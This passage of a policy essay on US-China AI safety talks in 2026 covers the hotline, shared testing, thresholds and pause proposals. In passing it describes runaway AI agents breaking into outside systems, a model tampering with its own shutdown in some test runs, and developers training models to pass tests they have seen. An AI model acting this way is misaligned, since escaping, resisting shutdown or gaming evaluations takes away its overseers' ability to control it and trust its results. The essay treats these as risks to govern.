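The Lima statement of November 2024 is narrower and more useful. It covers only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and a machine that launched a nuclear missile by itself would plainly violate it. It is less clear whether the statement allows an AI to read the radar and recommend a strike, leaving a president three minutes to decide. Neither side has to show the other how its nuclear command works, so the promise was easy to make but is impossible to verify. It also required no concession, since no leader has an obvious reason to give up the power to launch.

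Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). "Guardrails" here means limits that governments agree on, whereas engineers use the word for technical limits around a model.

On 20 September Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, discussed AI in New York. Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), a report on trade, mentioned the AI discussion in one sentence at the end. Bessent gave more detail to CNBC. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, he said they had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency hotline, and he hoped to work out protocols on runaway agents and on non-state actors, including hackers.

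The leaders confirmed the plan during Xi's state visit that week. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the two sides would exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs. It quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contact might help stability between the two countries last.

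The two governments did not even settle on a name for the subject. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua's announcement kept "artificial intelligence". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for the technology as a whole, but AI researchers normally reserve it for systems far beyond human ability. A reader who saw only the phrase "Super Intelligence Dialogue" could easily think the two governments had opened talks on the most extreme risks.

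### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue and the two sides to compare "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also wanted to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems.

Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. In the official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Guangming Online, ed. Xiong, 2026), Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump called for more cooperation on "super intelligence", alongside farm products and energy. The account does not mention a session of the AI dialogue. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI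 at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase absent from the Chinese account. It also reports that Trump said they did not go into a definition of superintelligence.

Back in Washington, Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described the rule once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Xiong's account contains neither version.

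On 24 November the Chinese magazine Caixin still said the next dialogue was set for that month. He Lifeng and Bessent may have counted the leaders' conversation as the November round, met without announcing it, or delayed the meeting. The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, so a missed session would not necessarily mean the dialogue has failed. But the governments have published no test method, list of reportable incidents or operating procedure from their two months of work.

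### Neither government wants to slow down

Neither Beijing nor Washington supported Dario Amodei's September proposal to pace frontier development. Beijing responded with its warning against fearmongering and confrontation. It had reason to be suspicious, because Amodei also wanted the democracies to keep a large lead. Trump refused too, writing on 24 September that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). He later explained that he wanted to preserve American leadership.

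Trump was right that China did not want a slowdown, but wrong if he meant that Xi wanted no safeguards. *'Under human control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi argued for them at the White House the same day. American officials were also discussing guardrails while Trump rejected them in public, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

Bessent leaves the pace of research to the companies. He told CNBC that OpenAI's management, not a swarm of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and that laboratories could slow their research whenever they liked. Any single company could, but this doesn't address the reason companies give for hurrying, which is that their rivals will not wait.

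The gap between American and Chinese models makes a joint slowdown hard to design. Suppose American models are six months ahead. If every laboratory stopped on the same date, the American lead would last as long as the halt, which gives Beijing reason to refuse. If laboratories instead stopped at the same level of ability, the Americans would stop first and the Chinese could spend the next six months catching up, so Washington has reason to refuse that version. Because Amodei wanted to keep the American lead, a common date looked like the real aim.

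### The United Nations, Shanghai and Washington

China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. Two days after the Washington announcement, a reporter asked the foreign ministry whether a bilateral dialogue, which seemed closer to the American model, marked a change of position (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China still supported the UN's role but was also willing to talk to the United States directly. In October, as Xinhua reported in *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi connected the two by proposing that China and the United States jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards".

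China has practical reasons to prefer the UN. Developing countries have a vote there, and Beijing is courting many of them with open models. China also belongs to the UN by right, while the network of AI safety institutes left it out at the start.

At the Shanghai conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed another body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is likely to be based in Shanghai. Beijing presents it as a way to give developing countries a share in AI, and TC260 wants it to work on safety as well. Washington was already hostile to the idea behind it. Three days before Li spoke, the Trump administration had published an AI Action Plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international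 control of AI. In Shenzhen, Trump likewise opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

In 2024 the two countries co-sponsored each other's UN General Assembly resolutions on AI. Both resolutions were non-binding and left out military uses, so each country gave up little by supporting them.

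The choice of forum depends partly on the problem. Two governments can run a hotline on their own, and involving 190 would probably make it work less well. But an agreement between Washington and Beijing is not enough to shut down a dangerous open-weight model running on servers in a third country. Beijing's argument for a wider forum is therefore sound for open-weight models, though it also suits China's diplomacy. However, no such forum could inspect American laboratories without Washington's consent.

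### Trade officials in charge of AI

He Lifeng and Bessent both manage economic policy. China's commerce ministry described their New York conversation as the first AI dialogue held under the trade consultation mechanism and said follow-up would continue under that mechanism, according to CCTV News. This arrangement helps because the two men already negotiate with each other, and each can take a problem to his president much faster than a standards engineer could.

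But neither runs an agency that tests models. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does that. The same department enforces the chip export controls, and on 16 November, three days before the leaders met, it tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. An American official who wants to compare shutdown tests with Chinese engineers may therefore work in the same department as the officials restricting those engineers' access to chips.

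Several bodies in China share the work, and the Asia Society found that neither country has given any one body clear authority to evaluate frontier risk.

If a Chinese company lost track of an AI agent, it might call the CAC, the industry ministry or the police. Whoever took the call would have to reach He Lifeng's team, which would contact the Treasury, which would then need someone able to judge whether an American network was in danger. Each step would take time, and each official might describe the problem a little differently. The two governments are also working on separate crisis communications between their armed forces, and an AI-run intrusion into a military network could fall under both channels or neither.

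Having trade officials handle AI also exposes it to trade disputes. On a 6 November call with Bessent and the US trade representative, He Lifeng objected to recent American economic restrictions. Xinhua's report of the call did not mention AI. Six days later, a China Daily editorial said the United States contradicted itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. The leaders' trade truce expires in January 2027. If it collapses, the officials responsible for AI incidents will also be fighting over tariffs.

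### What each kind of agreement would need

| Topic | Common definition | Verification | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | No published list of reportable incidents | Possible when an outside victim can confirm the attack | Enough to start, untested in a crisis |
| Shared test methods | Good for specific behaviours | Good for open models, poor for unreleased ones | Enough for harmless tests |
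| Misuse by non-state actors | Good for ordinary crime, poor for hacking with state ties | Case by case, from evidence | Some, from work on drugs and fraud |
| Capability thresholds | Scientists have drafts, governments have none in common | Needs access to models before release | Little |
| A pause | None | Would need inspection of data centres | Almost none |

#### Incident notification

An alert is useful even if the recipient cannot check everything in it. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Both understood what a nuclear explosion was, but Washington and Beijing have not said what counts as a serious AI incident. Their public statements also do not specify who will staff the channel or what must follow an alert, according to EconoTimes'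 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Chinese negotiators seem to know this. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will China and the US discuss in their November AI dialogue?"), Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, says that people involved on the Chinese side were short of time in September and planned to take up specifics in November. It says they had yet to settle which incidents to report, how soon to report them, what information to share and what to do if one side fails to report.

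A short list of reportable events would work better than a definition of loss of control. The governments could agree to report any agent that leaves a test and enters an outside system, any theft of a frontier model's weights, and any copy of a frontier model that its developer cannot find. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify without a debate over whether people had lost control. China would then have to report to other governments some near misses that TC260's emergency guide could rank low domestically.

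When an agent attacks another company, the victim can confirm the report, but nobody outside a laboratory can confirm a near miss inside it, and a government can pass on only what its companies have told it. Sending an alert also means admitting a weakness that the other side may exploit. Zhong Yan used OpenAI's runaway agents to argue that American governance had failed, and American critics would surely use a Chinese alert the same way.

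Either government might also refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. An AI channel is meant for calls about bad news, which leaders are most likely to refuse.

#### Shared test methods

The overlap in wording helps with tests, and people on both sides want to use it. Zhou Bowen of TC260 has asked for ways to recognise test results across borders, and Bessent has offered to exchange best practices.

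Engineers could start by exchanging tests that are harmless to share, such as a shutdown test. Both sides might run it on a Chinese model that anyone can download and compare results. If a Beijing team finds that the model tampers with the shutdown in 12 per cent of runs and a Washington team finds 30 per cent, they can look for the technical cause without having to trust each other's honesty. Tests for biological weapons and many hacking tests are riskier to share, because a good test can reveal what an attacker needs to know.

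Closed and unreleased models are harder to check. The companies would have to run the tests themselves and report the scores, and a company could train a model to pass a test it had seen. Sharing test methods therefore helps both countries find problems in their own models but gives neither much assurance about the other's.

#### Misuse by non-state actors

Both governments fear criminals and terrorists with capable models, and they can build on their existing cooperation against crime. According to Xiong, Xi said in Shenzhen that cooperation against drugs and telecom and online fraud had produced results. In each case, one country hands over evidence about a suspect, and the other decides whether to act. Police could handle an AI-built worm aimed at WeChat users the same way, without agreeing on any theory of AI risk.

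Governments can agree on less once politics is involved. They sometimes hire or tolerate private hackers, so a group that one side calls criminal may be working for the other. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks, while Chen Yixin's September essay named American models as tools that make attacks cheaper. Chen's "hostile forces" also include people who spread political rumours, so an American official who helped China find them would be helping with censorship.

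The remedies would also affect countries unequally. Withholding the weights of models that are good at hacking would mostly burden Chinese companies, which make most of the capable open models.

#### Capability thresholds

In the London statement and the Shanghai framework, scientists have drafted much of what governments could agree on. But China has no binding threshold of its own to offer, and Trump has resisted new limits.

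In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("The US-China AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes a more modest subject, namely what developers have to do before they release a system. Governments could, for instance, require every developer to test for tampering and deception, keep the records and name the person who approved the release. They could do this without agreeing on a common numerical threshold. A developer could follow the procedure and still release a dangerous model, but each government would at least know that someone had tested it.

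A true threshold would require outsiders to examine models before release, since the summer's worst incidents happened during tests. American companies have let METR examine some of their internal models. They would be very unlikely to let a Chinese state laboratory do the same, and Chinese companies have as much reason to keep out an American one. An institute in a third country might be acceptable to both. Britain's institute has already tested a Chinese model, Kimi K3.

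#### A pause

A pause would need more of everything the other agreements need. The governments would have to define which work must stop, whether by computing power, by what the models can do or by kind of research. Large training runs use so many chips and so much electricity that satellites can find the buildings, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or serving customers, so inspectors would have to go in. The inspectors would still miss better algorithms, which let a laboratory make progress with the chips it is allowed to use.

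American chip controls work against this by encouraging China to build its own chips, which American companies and officials will find harder to count. Each side would also have to believe that the other would not resume in secret, and neither currently wants to stop at all.

### Do vague words help or hurt?

The best argument for vague wording is that it lets talks begin before the two sides agree on definitions. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), by three specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, argues that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before a crisis comes. If negotiators had insisted on defining loss of control in September, they would probably still be working on the definition. The phrase "human control" let Xi speak in his usual terms and let Bessent talk about keeping human judgment in command,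 and both could defend it at home.

American and Chinese diplomats have relied on such wording for much more dangerous questions. In the communiqué that established relations in 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. The Chinese text uses 承认, which can also mean "recognises". The two governments still disagree about what Washington accepted, but trade, travel and scientific exchange grew for decades because neither insisted on settling the question.

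An incident channel doesn't allow that patience. If copies of an open-weight Chinese model started spreading through American hospital networks on a Saturday night, Washington might send an alert about a "loss of control" and ask Beijing to stop the model. A Chinese official used to the broad meaning of *shikong* could take it for a malfunction and forward it to the developer, which would answer truthfully that it cannot recall a model it has published. The Americans, believing they had reported an emergency, would take that as a refusal. Beijing would think Washington was blaming China for something a stranger did with a free download. Both governments would then have a reason to distrust the channel, even though they had kept the September agreement.

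The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. A Chinese laboratory might contain a runaway agent within an hour, rank the incident low under TC260's guide and report nothing abroad. If the story leaked weeks later, American officials could conclude that Beijing had hidden it.

Yuyuan Tantian's first suggestion is that the dialogue settle what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours are serious loss of control. Agreement on this would deal with both cases, but the other work need not wait for it. Officials can leave "human control" undefined in a leaders' statement and still write exact instructions for the person who answers the phone at night. A drill would show them where the instructions fail. Each side could send the other a fictional alert, write down what it expects to happen next, and compare answers before a real incident involves a hospital.
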